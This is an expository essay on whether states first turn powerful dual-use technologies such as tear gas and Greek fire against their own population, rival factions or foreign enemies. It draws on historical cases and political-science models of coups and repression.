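# How powerful dual-use technologies are first used within a political community

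## What counts as the first use of a technology inside a political community

Many technologies have both civilian and coercive uses, and writers on security usually call them dual-use. Some are also decisive, meaning they let their holder defeat opponents who lack them. A state that gains such a technology can use it against another state, its own population, or rivals for power at home, and which of these it targets first has varied. The United States first used the atomic bomb on a foreign enemy, at Hiroshima in August 1945. *From irritant to tear-gas*, a history published by The Trench, reports that French police first used tear gas on a man in France in March 1913, more than a year before French soldiers fired it at Germans.

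One hypothesis is that holders of powerful technologies tend to use them first inside their own political community, meaning the people who live under one claimed sovereign authority, including those who dispute who should hold it. The hypothesis has no standard formulation and remains unproven. Whether states first use a new capability at home or abroad, and under what conditions, bears on who should be trusted with it. Citizens can worry mainly about foreign holders, and reasonably trust their own government with the capability, if states nearly always use it abroad first. But if states often use it at home first, their own government is part of the danger, and courts, legislatures or a divided command need some control over the capability before it arrives. Governments now face that choice over facial recognition and advanced AI.

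### Four categories of use

In internal coercion, rulers use a technology against members of their own population, such as protesters, strikers or rebels. For example, tear gas drove strikers out of the Renault factory at Boulogne-Billancourt in November 1938. In factional use, one contender for power uses the technology against another in the same state, in a coup, a succession struggle or a civil war, as when officers send tanks to the presidential palace. External use is directed against another state or its forces, as when French soldiers fired tear gas at German troops in Alsace in August 1914.

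Imperial policing is the use of a technology against colonised people whom a state rules without admitting them to the ruling community. Britain's bombing of Iraqi villages from the air in the 1920s is an example. Such uses need a separate count because they are neither clearly internal nor clearly external. The victims live under the ruler's claimed authority, which makes the use look internal, but they have no share in that authority, and the rulers often regard them as foreigners.

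Internal coercion and factional use both happen inside the political community, but they threaten different people. A government that gasses strikers is using power it already holds, while a faction may be trying to take power from the government. Rules that bind only the government will not stop a faction.

### How the date changes with the milestone

"First" is ambiguous too, because a technology passes several milestones before its use becomes routine. French tear gas, whose active ingredient was ethyl bromoacetate, reached nearly all of them on different dates.

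| Milestone | Meaning | French tear gas |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone first makes the thing | Two British chemists published the synthesis in 1858 |
| Acquisition | An armed force or police force adds it to its equipment | Paris police, autumn 1912 |
| First use | The first documented operational use of any kind | March 1913 |
| First internal use | The first documented internal coercion or factional use | March 1913, on one barricaded man; November 1938, on strikers |
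| Habitual internal use | Police or soldiers reach for it as a matter of routine | Against strikers and crowds, later than November 1938 |

The man in March 1913 was a disturbed young person whom the police wanted to remove from a building. He belonged to the population that the police governed, so his case meets the definition of internal coercion, and March 1913 stands as the date of first internal use, about seventeen months before external use. If only political opponents and strikers counted, external use would have come first by twenty-four years. Because he was not a rebel or protester, his case is weak evidence that rulers turn new weapons on their opponents, and the target has to appear beside the date to make this clear.

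Judging first use by intention would give yet another order. The Trench traces the police weapon to a secret army commission of November 1905, which was looking for ways to clear defenders out of fortifications. On that view, the technology was military from the start, and the police merely used it before the army did.

Even a well-documented acquisition can be hard to date. The Auckland Star's *New Police Weapon* (1912) carried a cable from Paris, dated 4 September, reporting that the French police had already adopted a bomb that temporarily blinded its targets. The Trench puts the adoption after the last official tests, which it dates to September and October. A few weeks make no difference in this case, but the date of a medieval weapon may be uncertain by decades, and an error that large could reverse the order of events.

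Much of the quantitative evidence concerns acquisition. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) presents a data set of 29 arms technologies since 1816. It counts a state as "using" a technology in any year in which the technology formed part of the armament of the military or another branch of government, excluding experimental prototypes and manufacturers' samples. This rule is sensible for tracking how arms spread, but it equates use with possession. For example, the French army adopted its first effective breech-loading artillery in 1877, but that date does not show whom the guns were later aimed at.

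A first use also does not have to succeed. French troops fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, but 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes the weapons as extremely ineffective. A technology may become decisive only years after its first use, when different people control it.

### Civil wars, colonies and rebel provinces

The four categories assume that an observer can tell who belongs to the community and who governs it. In a civil war both sides claim to be the state, so each describes its own violence as law enforcement and the other side's as rebellion. Armitage (2017), in *Civil Wars*, a history of the idea since republican Rome, argues that whether people call a conflict a civil war often depends on whether they are rulers or rebels, victors or vanquished. Lawfare quotes his conclusion that civil war "has had no stable identity or agreed definition". Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence*,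 observes that after the fighting stops, the losers often claim the label "civil war" because it readmits them to the nation, and the winners refuse it for the same reason.

Kalyvas defines a civil war as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity between parties who were subject to a common authority when the hostilities began. This definition does not depend on who was right. Because only the parties' status at the outset matters, a faction cannot leave the political community by winning or by declaring that it has left.

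The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel took nearly the opposite view. As The New Republic explains, he thought that a civil war had already split one political community into two separate and hostile societies, so international law should govern the conflict. The American Declaration of Independence used the same reasoning to recast a civil war within the British Empire as a war between countries. If Vattel is right, factional use hardly exists in a civil war, because the two sides are already separate societies. His view would settle by definition whether a use is inward or outward, and it would class struggles in which a new weapon decides who rules a country with foreign wars, whereas Kalyvas's test keeps the two separate.

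Colonies raise a different difficulty, and the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816, has changed how it classifies wars in them. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, explains that the project used to separate the core of a state from its periphery. A territory belonged to the core only if no constitutional provision denied its people a part in government and no restriction was based on ethnicity, race or religion. The project classed a government's war against people outside the core as international, even when the fighting took place within the state's own borders. It later used recognised territory instead, which moved thirty wars from the international list to the internal one, including the Polish risings of 1831 and 1863, the Hungarian war of 1848 and the Tibetan war of 1956.

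The abandoned rule is in one way better for identifying imperial policing, because that category depends on membership in the political community, and borders are a poor guide to membership. Its serious flaw is that a government could strip a minority of its rights, and repression of that minority would then no longer count as internal. A safer rule limits imperial policing to people whom a state conquered or colonised and never admitted as members, and treats the repression of a disenfranchised minority at home as internal coercion. Poland and Tibet remain arguable cases under any rule.

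The Correlates of War project has a rule that covers rebel provinces with foreign help. It assigns each war to one category at a time according to who does the "bulk of the fighting", which Sarkees defines as causing the most battle deaths. When an outside state takes over the bulk of the fighting from the rebels, the civil war ends and a war between states begins. The project therefore records Pakistan's war in Bengal as internal until 2 December 1971 and as a war between states from 3 December, because of India's intervention. It makes the same switch for Kosovo between 23 and 24 March 1999.

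This works well for counting each war only once, but it can mislead when dating the use of a weapon. A Pakistani gun crew that shelled Bengali rebels on both days did the same thing to the same people, even though the label of the war had changed. It makes more sense to classify each use by who fired and at whom.

### The Hundred Years War as a worked example

England and France fought on and off between 1337 and 1453, and a historian can describe the same campaigns as a foreign invasion or as a struggle over who was king of France. Under a treaty of 1259, the English kings held their lands in south-western France as vassals of the French king, so Edward III of England was both a foreign sovereign and, as Duke of Aquitaine, a subject of the French crown. Maddicott's *The Origins of the Hundred Years War* records that he took the title of King of France at Ghent on 26 January 1340. According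 to *Edward III and the Plantagenet Claim to the French Throne* (2001), this turned a feudal squabble between lord and vassal into a war between two contenders for the same succession.

If Edward's title to the French crown is decisive, English arms in France were in factional use from then on. But there is good reason to doubt that it is decisive, because the same study presents the claim as mainly a bargaining tool, with which Edward hoped to win more land and end French sovereignty over it. The Flemings also used the claim, to present their rebellion as loyalty. They told Pope Benedict XII that he could not excommunicate them for breaking their oaths to the French crown, because Edward was the rightful king of France.

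The Treaty of Troyes of 1420, which Holinshed's chronicle gives in English as *The articles & appointments of peace*, left Charles VI of France his crown for life, made Henry V of England his regent, and promised the crown to Henry and his heirs after Charles's death. In the twelfth article, Henry undertook to bring back to obedience the towns and people who supported Charles's disinherited son, the Dauphin, and who are called "rebels" there. By the treaty's terms, an English siege of a town loyal to the Dauphin was internal coercion by the lawful government of France against Frenchmen. But under the twenty-seventh article, each realm would keep its own laws and neither would be subject to the laws of the other, so the treaty provided for one king over two political communities.

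Loyalties were no clearer. Frankland's *After Agincourt*, a collection of sources for schools, recounts the rival coronations of the Dauphin as Charles VII at Reims in 1429 and of Henry V's young son, Henry VI, in Paris in 1431. The Burgundians, one of the two great French parties, allied with the English after their duke's murder in 1419 and switched to Charles's side in 1435. The chronicler Jean de Wavrin fought for the French at Agincourt and for the English at Verneuil nine years later, against an army that was partly Scottish. It is therefore hard to say whether Charles, whose artillery helped him retake Normandy by 1450, was expelling a foreign garrison or subduing subjects who had sworn loyalty to another king.

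Kalyvas's test gives a usable answer if it is applied to the combatants rather than to the war as a whole. The Burgundians and the Dauphin's party had lived under one crown before they fought, so a weapon that either used on the other was in factional use. Most English soldiers had never lived under French authority, so a gun that Charles's army aimed at an English garrison was in external use, whatever title Henry VI bore. By this test, the war was chiefly external, with a French civil war inside it. A historian who gives more weight to legal title will disagree, and where the two readings differ on whether internal or external use came first, a report should give both.

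### Five facts for every case

Comparing technologies as unlike as an incendiary liquid and a telegraph line requires the same few facts about each:

- the date of first use, of any kind;
- the date of first internal use, whether internal coercion or factional use, with imperial policing noted separately;
- the gap between these two dates, which is zero when the holder turned the technology inward first and stays open when nobody has yet done so;
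- who controlled the technology at the time, for instance an army, a police force, a court or a private firm;
- how many willing people its use required.

For French tear gas, both dates are March 1913, so the gap is zero. The Paris police were in control, and a single police team was enough.

Who controlled the technology and how many people were needed to use it help explain the order of events that the dates record. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers to fire on their compatriots risks many of them refusing, and a faction that needs thousands of conspirators will struggle to keep its plot secret. A device that a few loyal specialists can operate removes much of both problems. The number of people needed will usually be a rough estimate, and it should include those who supply and maintain the technology if they could withhold it.

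### The selection problem

Even perfect dates for a set of famous cases would not show how often rulers turn new technologies inward, because famous cases are not a representative sample. Suppose that states acquired a hundred decisive technologies and turned twenty of them inward first, and that historians remember fifteen of those twenty, because the episodes were shocking, but only twenty of the other eighty. Inward use would then come first in fifteen of the thirty-five remembered cases, or 43 per cent, when the true figure was 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same kind of distortion arises whenever one kind of case is more memorable than the other.

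Restraint is especially easy to miss, because a police force that considered a new weapon and quietly declined it would seldom leave even a brief record. The Paris police also received a gas hand grenade, which they refused to use because its splinters were dangerous, and a gas gun, which they never fired in an operation because it was too complicated. The Trench mentions both only because the rest of the programme became historically important.

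Hariri and Wingender began collecting their data to study internal repression, so they reasonably left out technologies that states rarely use internally, such as ballistic missiles. But their list would bias an estimate of the share of arms technologies that states turn on their own people, because it excludes many of the technologies least likely to be used that way.

There are errors in the opposite direction too. A war between states usually leaves two sets of archives, while the victims of repression or colonial conquest may leave none. The founders of the Correlates of War project at first omitted the deaths of non-state fighters in colonial and imperial wars because those deaths, in a phrase Sarkees quotes, "often went uncounted or unrecorded". When the project later included estimates of them, the number of such wars on its list rose significantly. Its definition of war still requires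 combat by both sides, so a massacre of people who could not fight back does not appear on the list.

Some weapons coerce people at home without being fired. Hariri and Wingender point out that a government's overwhelming force may keep people from voicing demands for reform. A weapon that works this way has an acquisition date but perhaps no date of first internal use, and in the record it looks the same as a weapon that the ruler never thought of using at home. Undocumented use can also only make the recorded date of first internal use too late, so a new document from a police archive could always overturn a finding that external use came first.

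## Why rulers might turn a new weapon inward or outward

The dates of first use show the order in which a ruler chose his targets, but not why. Three competing hypotheses could explain the order, and each predicts a different historical record.

- Inward first: the people most likely to remove a ruler live in his own country, so he turns a new weapon on them before he turns it on foreigners. First internal use should come before external use, and the forces that guard the regime should get the weapon early.
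- Outward first: rivalry between states pays for new weapons, and war is where armies test them. External use should come first, and internal use may never follow.
- Outward, then home: soldiers and officials learn a method on foreigners or colonised people and bring it back. External use or imperial policing should come first, internal use should follow, and the same people or equipment should appear in both.

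Factional use complicates all three, because the person who turns the weapon on a rival is often not the ruler who bought it.

### Domestic threats and the cost of soldiers

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European governments with protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. He thought many governments met this definition because their own taxes and repression were often the largest threat to their subjects' livelihoods. In his account, states grew out of power holders' attempts to monopolise violence in the territory around their bases. Early modern kings needed lords' private troops to fight wars, but the same lords could join a rebellion or a foreign enemy. The Tudors therefore broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII's minister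 Richelieu began a similar disarmament in the 1620s, although nobles still raised armies a generation later in the civil wars known as the Fronde.

Tilly also reports a simple model by the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes, spends 50 million on holding off foreign enemies and controlling his subjects, and keeps 25 million. If a new weapon cut his costs to 40 million, he would keep 35 million, whether the saving came from cheaper wars or cheaper repression.

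This gives rulers a motive to coerce their subjects, but it does not show that they do so before they fight abroad. In Tilly's account, war drove the whole process, because rulers needed money to fight competitors and extracted it from their subjects. He also warned that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better used as a source of hypotheses than as a test of them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), express the domestic threat as a "revolution constraint". In their simplest model, the poor can overthrow the rich and share out the country's whole income, but the revolution destroys a fraction μ of it. If the rich receive a share θ of income, the poor receive 1 − θ without a revolution and 1 − μ after one, so they gain by revolting whenever θ is greater than μ. For example, if the rich receive 60 per cent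 and a revolution would destroy 40 per cent, revolting would raise the poor from 40 to 60 per cent of the original income. To prevent it, the rich must redistribute, share power or repress. Promises of redistribution may not be enough, because the rich can break them once the threat of revolt has passed, which is why, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, elites sometimes grant the vote instead.

A weapon can change this calculation by making revolution more destructive for those who attempt it. In the example, a weapon that raised the loss to 70 per cent would leave the poor with 30 per cent after a revolution, less than they already have. A weapon can also make repression easier for the elite. Either effect helps the ruler at home, even if he never fires the weapon.

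Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the army does what the elite wants. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, drop that assumption. In their model, an elite needs a fixed number of soldiers to repress the citizens, and once those soldiers exist they can seize power for themselves. The elite can allow democracy, build an army and pay it enough to stay loyal, or build an army and risk a coup. In the basic version the gamble never pays, so the elite builds an army only if repression is likely enough to succeed. The yearly wage that keeps a soldier loyal is

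w = β[γm + (1 − γ)a]

where γ is the chance that a coup would succeed, m is a soldier's income under a military dictatorship, a is his income as a civilian in a democracy if the coup failed, and β is a discount for having to wait. A military government would divide all the tax revenue among its soldiers, so m rises as the army shrinks.

Hariri and Wingender treat the number of soldiers in this model as a measure of soldiers' productivity. They infer that better arms, which let fewer soldiers do the same work, should make autocracies last longer. The wage formula complicates that inference, because each soldier costs more when there are fewer of them.

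### A hypothetical weapon that doubles each soldier's effect

In an example with invented figures, a ruler needs 10,000 soldiers to put down a revolt. A military government could collect 100 million crowns a year, and an ordinary citizen in a democracy would live on 1,000 crowns. A new weapon then doubles what each soldier can do, so 5,000 are enough. The calculation leaves out the discount β and the small amount that discharged soldiers would add to output.

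| | Old weapon | New weapon, same coup risk | New weapon, doubled coup risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers needed | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that a coup would succeed | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Income per soldier under military rule | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wage that prevents a coup | 3,250 | 5,750 | 10,500 |
| Total wage bill | 32.5 million | 28.75 million | 52.5 million |

If the risk of a coup stays the same, the ruler employs half as many soldiers, but his wage bill falls by only about 12 per cent, because each soldier could expect twice as large a share of the spoils and must be paid more to stay loyal. If the weapon works as well against the palace guard as against a crowd, it may also make a coup more likely to succeed, and the ruler then pays more than he did without it. He saves most if soldiers can use the weapon against protesters but not against him.

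The soldiers' power to refuse orders changes more sharply. Suppose the ruler has 12,000 soldiers and one in four would refuse to fire on a crowd. The other 9,000 would be too few with the old weapon, but with the new one he needs only 5,000 and can choose them from the region or ethnic group he trusts most. However, if he dismisses the rest to save money, he has no reserve, and each refusal removes twice as large a share of the force he needs.

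In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers never simply refuse to repress in equilibrium, because those who neither repress nor rebel lose their wage and do no better than they would in a coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues that this kind of disloyalty is central, since an army can bring down a dictator just by failing to defend him against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler. Only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite reliably makes them fight for him. If Paine is right, a weapon that works with a few willing operators is worth more to a dictator than the wages it saves.

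The 2010 model gives only limited support to the inward-first hypothesis. It sets the number of soldiers needed for national defence at zero, so its army can use force only in domestic politics. The model therefore shows why a ruler would want a weapon for use at home, but not that he would use it there before using it abroad.

### Factional use and the guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. According to The American Prospect (2012), dictators who need repression are vulnerable to their soldiers if they rely on them and to the masses if they don't. Gamal Abdel Nasser took power in Egypt through his alliances in the army, and he distrusted the army afterwards because other officers could do the same. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures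 from earlier research in which coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

In the usual form of the dilemma, a more serious outside threat forces a ruler to build a stronger army, which makes a coup more likely. McMahon and Slantchev think this overlooks that a general who seizes power must then defeat the same enemy himself.

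A strong outside enemy can keep a general loyal. In a made-up example, personal rule is worth 1 to a general and his present position 0.5, but he gets neither value if the enemy wins. A coup succeeds four times in five and gains him nothing if it fails, and attempting one subtracts 0.1 whether or not it succeeds. If he would defeat the enemy nine times in ten, a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62 to him and loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so he rebels. If he would defeat a stronger enemy only three times in ten, a coup is worth 0.14 and loyalty 0.15, so he stays loyal.

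In the model, coups never happen when the ruler and the general both know how serious the threat is, because the ruler makes the army only as strong as it can be without becoming disloyal. Sometimes that army is too weak to meet the threat properly. Coups become possible when the general knows more than the ruler. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small keeps the army weak, which prevents a coup but leaves the country in danger if a large enemy appears. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large arms the general, who turns on him if it proves small. A new weapon could worsen these risks, since officers usually learn what a rival's version can do before ministers do.

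Two features of McMahon and Slantchev's model affect what it implies about first use. Its "external" threat includes any challenger outside the government, so a serious domestic rebellion can keep generals loyal just as a foreign war can. McMahon and Slantchev also assume that military resources are equally useful in war and in a coup, though they concede that submarines and fighter jets may not be. A faction can use tanks to surround a ministry but cannot use a submarine crew to hold a broadcasting station, so factional use should come early for weapons that work in a capital city and late or never for the rest.

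Rulers try to escape the dilemma by coup-proofing, or taking steps to stop the armed forces from overthrowing them, which often makes those forces weaker in battle. They disperse units, make commanders communicate through central channels, or recruit officers from groups that benefit from the regime. Under apartheid, South Africa admitted only whites to combat roles. Muammar Qaddafi, who had come to power in a coup, deliberately kept Libya's army weak. Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when the survival of the state depended on it.

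Rulers can also set one armed force against another, which the political scientist Erica De Bruin calls counterbalancing. Her main finding, reported in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, is that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police and similar forces outside the military command. Tilly describes European governments doing something similar when they built police forces that were separate from their armies and therefore less useful to rebellious magnates.

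The inward-first hypothesis predicts whom a ruler will use a new weapon against, and coup-proofing adds a prediction about who will receive it first. A ruler who fears his generals can be expected to give a weapon that works in city streets to his guard before the army, even when the army needs it at the front. If the army gets it years before the guard, fear of a coup was probably not the reason for the purchase.

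### Foreign rivals and the security dilemma

Rulers might turn a new weapon outward because no higher authority can protect states from one another. A state that arms itself for defence looks threatening to its neighbours, which arm themselves in turn, and all of them may end up less safe. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A new weapon often creates both conditions for a time. Its holder may also have a reason to use it quickly, before rivals copy it and the holder loses its lead.

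Foreign war also leads rulers to raise the money for new weapons. Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms* summarises a familiar account of how this worked in early modern Europe. Muskets took little training and were most effective in volleys, so success in war required large armies, and large armies required tax collectors, recruiters and supply officials. In this account, rulers' need for money and manpower gave their subjects some bargaining power, and rulers had to grant legal rights to their creditors and representation to their taxpayers.

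Rulers also have simpler reasons to use a new weapon on outsiders first. Soldiers are usually more willing to fire on foreigners than on their neighbours, and a ruler who shells one of his own towns kills people and destroys property he could tax. An untested weapon may also fail, and a ruler might prefer that it fail on a distant battlefield rather than before a crowd in his capital.

The theory of the security dilemma explains why states buy weapons better than it explains how they use them. Two rivals who fear each other's arsenals may buy the same weapon and never fire it at each other, but either can still use it on people who cannot retaliate. A government can also present a weapon as national defence when it mainly wants to use it at home. Funding from the defence budget is therefore only weak evidence of why a government bought a weapon.

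Foreign threats may even make factional use less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to a new democracy that has inherited a strong army and faces a possible invasion. Without the threat, soldiers expect the democracy to disband them whatever it promises, so they are tempted to seize power first. With the threat, the democracy needs them, so its promises are credible. McMahon and Slantchev also find that danger makes armies loyal, but in their model this is because the general is afraid of having to face the enemy himself. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, soldiers in a new democracy become dangerous when an enemy goes away, even if everyone knows it has gone. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, by contrast, a ruler who knew the enemy had gone could cut the army's resources in time to prevent a coup.

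### Methods that return from abroad

Some critics of European empires argued that violence abroad comes back to the country that committed it. The Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that Nazism applied to Europeans methods that Europe had until then kept for colonised people in Algeria, India and Africa. Hannah Arendt wrote of the "boomerang effect" of imperialism in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She thought that colonial officials had learned to rule by racial hierarchy and administrative decree, outside the legal limits that bound governments at home, and that these habits could return to Europe. Both writers were more concerned with methods of rule than with the acquisition of weapons.

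In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), a book about the United States, the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall describe three ways that foreign intervention can bring methods of control home. The first is through human capital, as people who serve in interventions learn to control hostile populations and take those skills into jobs at home. The second is organisational, since agencies that grew during an intervention look for new work afterwards, and officials who succeeded abroad rise within them. The third is through physical capital, because equipment built for use abroad is cheap to reuse.

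Ralph Van Deman's career illustrates the first two mechanisms. As an army officer, he helped build an intelligence system in the American-ruled Philippines that kept files on large numbers of Filipinos. In 1917 he set up a military intelligence section in Washington, which watched American citizens during the First World War. The Department of Defense programme that passes surplus military gear to local police forces is an example of the equipment mechanism.

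Like many of the best-known boomerang cases, Van Deman's work in the Philippines was imperial policing rather than external use. Officials can try out a method freely in a colony because the people there cannot vote them out.

It is hard to show that foreign interventions bring new methods home to the police, because great powers fight and occupy somewhere in most decades, and almost any method their police adopt will already have been used abroad. American cities had crime and unrest of their own, so they might have bought armoured vehicles and built up files on radicals without any experience abroad. To support the hypothesis, a case needs a documented link, such as a named officer, a training manual or a shipment of equipment, and ideally a comparison with a similar country that did not intervene abroad. Methods can also pass from the police to the army, as tear gas did in France when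 the army adopted it from the Paris police.

### What weapons cost and who can own them

An older argument is that a city had to share power with the people who fought its battles, and that the price of weapons affected how many people could fight. As Hariri and Wingender summarise him, Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy. Only the rich could afford to keep horses, a farmer of middling means could buy his own armour, and a rower needed no equipment of his own.

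In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the proportion of the population that a state uses for military purposes. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality, because rulers who depend on many people have to offer them something. Cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so strengthened the demand for political rights. Tanks and aircraft later weakened that pressure by making the mass army obsolete.

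George Orwell reached a similar view in his October 1945 essay "You and the Atomic Bomb". He thought that expensive weapons favour despotism, whereas cheap and simple ones mean that "the common people have a chance" (quoted in Hariri and Wingender). He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical and rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic. Because only a few states could afford atomic bombs, he expected them to avoid using the bombs on one another and to rule over populations that could no longer rebel. Yet the bomb did not help the French in Algeria or the Americans in Vietnam defeat guerrillas with light arms, because it was far too destructive for the task. A weapon's cost is therefore a poor predictor of its use at home if rulers cannot use it against rebels without also hitting the people around them.

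Hariri and Wingender give the cost argument a modern form. They describe a "coercive imbalance", in which a state's arms are more advanced than its economy, and test the idea on cross-country data.

Many historians object that these theories credit technology with changes that politics caused. The medievalist Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup made mounted knights, and therefore feudalism, possible. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked this argument the next year as technical determinism. Byzantine and Chinese horsemen also had stirrups, but their societies did not develop feudalism like that of France. Andreski's ratio has exceptions too. The Soviet Union armed millions of conscripts in the Second World War and remained a dictatorship, while Western European democracies have replaced their conscripts with small professional forces and remained democracies.

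On this view, institutions determine who controls a weapon, and whoever controls it chooses the target. Central American states are useful to compare because they could buy much the same arms in the first half of the twentieth century. Costa Rica had only one coup between 1891 and 1948 and disbanded its army in 1949, while Guatemala and El Salvador had highly repressive military dictatorships in the 1950s. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to inequality, since an elite of large landowners had more to lose from democracy and so more reason to maintain an army. They note that around 1950 there were about 11 agricultural workers per farm in Costa Rica, 38 in El Salvador and 48 in Guatemala. The comparison is only suggestive, because a civil war had broken up Costa Rica's forces before the government abolished them.

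*Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, by Meng and Paine, argues that rebel leaders have to delegate authority to their commanders to win. When they take power, their long shared fight makes promises of power-sharing believable, so their commanders are less likely to overthrow them. Political relationships like these can make it safe for a ruler to arm commanders with weapons that would invite a coup in another regime.

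Despite this objection, a weapon's cost matters because it limits how widely a government can distribute it. A legislature can decide whether a citizen militia or a royal guard gets rifles, but it cannot afford to give every household a fighter jet. Earlier weapons also helped produce some institutions, including parliaments if the account of musket armies is right. The most defensible version of the cost theory is only that an expensive weapon that few people can operate makes it easier for a small group to rule alone. Whether a group tries to do so depends on who controls the weapon and what they stand to lose.

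### Observations that would tell the hypotheses apart

Both outward hypotheses fit a case in which rulers use a weapon externally first and internally later, so the order of use alone cannot distinguish between them, but other evidence can help.

| Evidence | Inward first | Outward first | Outward, then home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First force to receive the weapon | Palace guard, police or internal troops | Field army or navy | Army abroad or colonial force |
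| Event before the purchase | Revolt, strike wave or failed coup | Rival's rearmament or a war | Intervention or occupation |
| Later internal use | Comes first or at the same time | Rare, or without a link to the war | Follows, with the same people, manuals or equipment |
| Finding that would count against it | A threatened ruler saves the weapon for foreign enemies | A state at war uses it on its subjects first | Police develop the method on their own |

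A case is informative only if the ruler had a real choice. A king who faces an invasion and no unrest will use a new weapon on the invaders even if he usually fears revolt more, and a dictator with no foreign enemies can only use it at home. The best test cases are those in which a ruler faced both kinds of threat when he first had a working weapon, and had only enough of it for one. The weapon must also suit both targets, which excludes weapons like siege guns that are no use against a scattered riot.

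Testing the boomerang hypothesis also requires comparing methods that states brought home with methods they used only abroad. If returning soldiers and surplus stocks bring methods home, this should happen more often after long occupations that train many people in their use than after short wars fought at a distance. If domestic unrest is the cause, police should adopt such methods when strikes and riots increase, whether or not their country has recently occupied another.

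## Greek fire in the Byzantine Empire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that warships of the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy vessels. The Byzantines called it liquid fire, sea fire or Roman fire. Emperors in Constantinople, now Istanbul, used it first against Arab fleets in the 670s and about fifty years later against the fleets of their own provinces. They kept its manufacture secret and close to the palace, an early case of rulers trying to control a weapon by limiting who could make it.

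### A heated liquid pumped from ships

No recipe survives. *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (Haldon 2006) reports wide agreement that the liquid was petroleum-based and had nothing to do with explosives. Popular accounts still add other ingredients, such as the quicklime and saltpetre (potassium nitrate, the main component of gunpowder) listed in Cartwright's *Greek Fire*. But Kokoszko and Leszka, in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, find no evidence of saltpetre in Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century. They also doubt the quicklime theory, because quicklime needs water to heat up and Greek fire burned without it.

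The evidence that Greek fire was made from petroleum comes partly from names. One Byzantine term for the weapon was "Median fire", and the sixth-century historian Procopius reports that some people called crude oil "Median oil". The Byzantines could also obtain crude oil from natural seeps on the north-east coast of the Black Sea. They probably added plant resin, which thickened the oil and made it stick to its target.

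Kokoszko and Leszka describe how the device probably worked. The crew heated the oil in an airtight container over a small brazier and raised the pressure with a pump called the *siphon*, which gave the whole device its name. When they released the oil, it shot out through a bronze-covered nozzle on a swivel, and a lamp or another flame at the mouth set it alight. Iron shields protected the operators from the heat.

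Haldon tested this design with a full-size replica, which he describes in his 2006 chapter. Open Forum's *The mystery of Greek fire* dates the trial to 2002 and says that his team chose a light, runny crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian. The replica threw a flame 10 to 15 metres and burned whatever was in the way within seconds. Kokoszko and Leszka put the flame's temperature at over 1,000°C.

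The trial proved that such a pump could work, but not that the Byzantines built one like it. The historian Theodoros Korres accepts that the liquid contained petroleum but thinks that crews threw it in pots from catapults. A ninth-century Latin manuscript in Wolfenbüttel supports the pump theory. It describes a furnace at the front of a ship, with a copper vessel of naphtha, tow and pitch above it and a bronze tube for squirting the contents at the enemy. The manuscript says that Saracens, meaning Arabs, used this device, which casts doubt on the idea of a Byzantine monopoly.

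Greek fire had a range of 15 metres, so a ship had to come almost alongside its target, in a favourable wind and a fairly calm sea. Enemies learned to keep their distance or to cover their hulls with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. *The Dromōn and the Byzantine navy* (Pryor, 2017) credits the fire and the ships that carried it with five centuries of superiority over Russian fleets, but only partial superiority over Muslim ones, and even that required the support of troops on land. Greek fire was therefore decisive mainly in close fighting, such as a battle in the narrow waters around the capital.

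### Arab fleets, 670s to 718

The main source for the weapon's origin is Theophanes the Confessor, a monk who wrote his chronicle in the early ninth century, some 140 years after the event. He says that Kallinikos, an architect from Heliopolis in Syria, fled to the Byzantines and made a sea fire that burned Arab ships and their crews. Historians usually place his arrival around 672. As Kokoszko and Leszka note, the passage does not make clear whether Kallinikos invented the liquid, the means of firing it, or both. Theophanes also mentions Byzantine ships with siphons shortly before he mentions Kallinikos, so the weapon may predate Kallinikos's arrival.

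The date of first use depends on the date of a siege, which historians also dispute. In the traditional account, Arab fleets attacked Constantinople from 674 to 678, and Cartwright dates the first use of Greek fire to 678. Other historians, including Marek Jankowiak, place the siege in the late 660s. If they are right, Greek fire came too late to help save the capital from that siege and was first used against Arab ships in a later campaign of the 670s. On either dating, its first documented target was a foreign fleet.

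The Byzantines used Greek fire again when the Arabs besieged Constantinople in 717 and 718. A Bulgar army, then allied with the empire, also helped them win by attacking the besiegers from the rear. The Arabs withdrew on 15 August 718.

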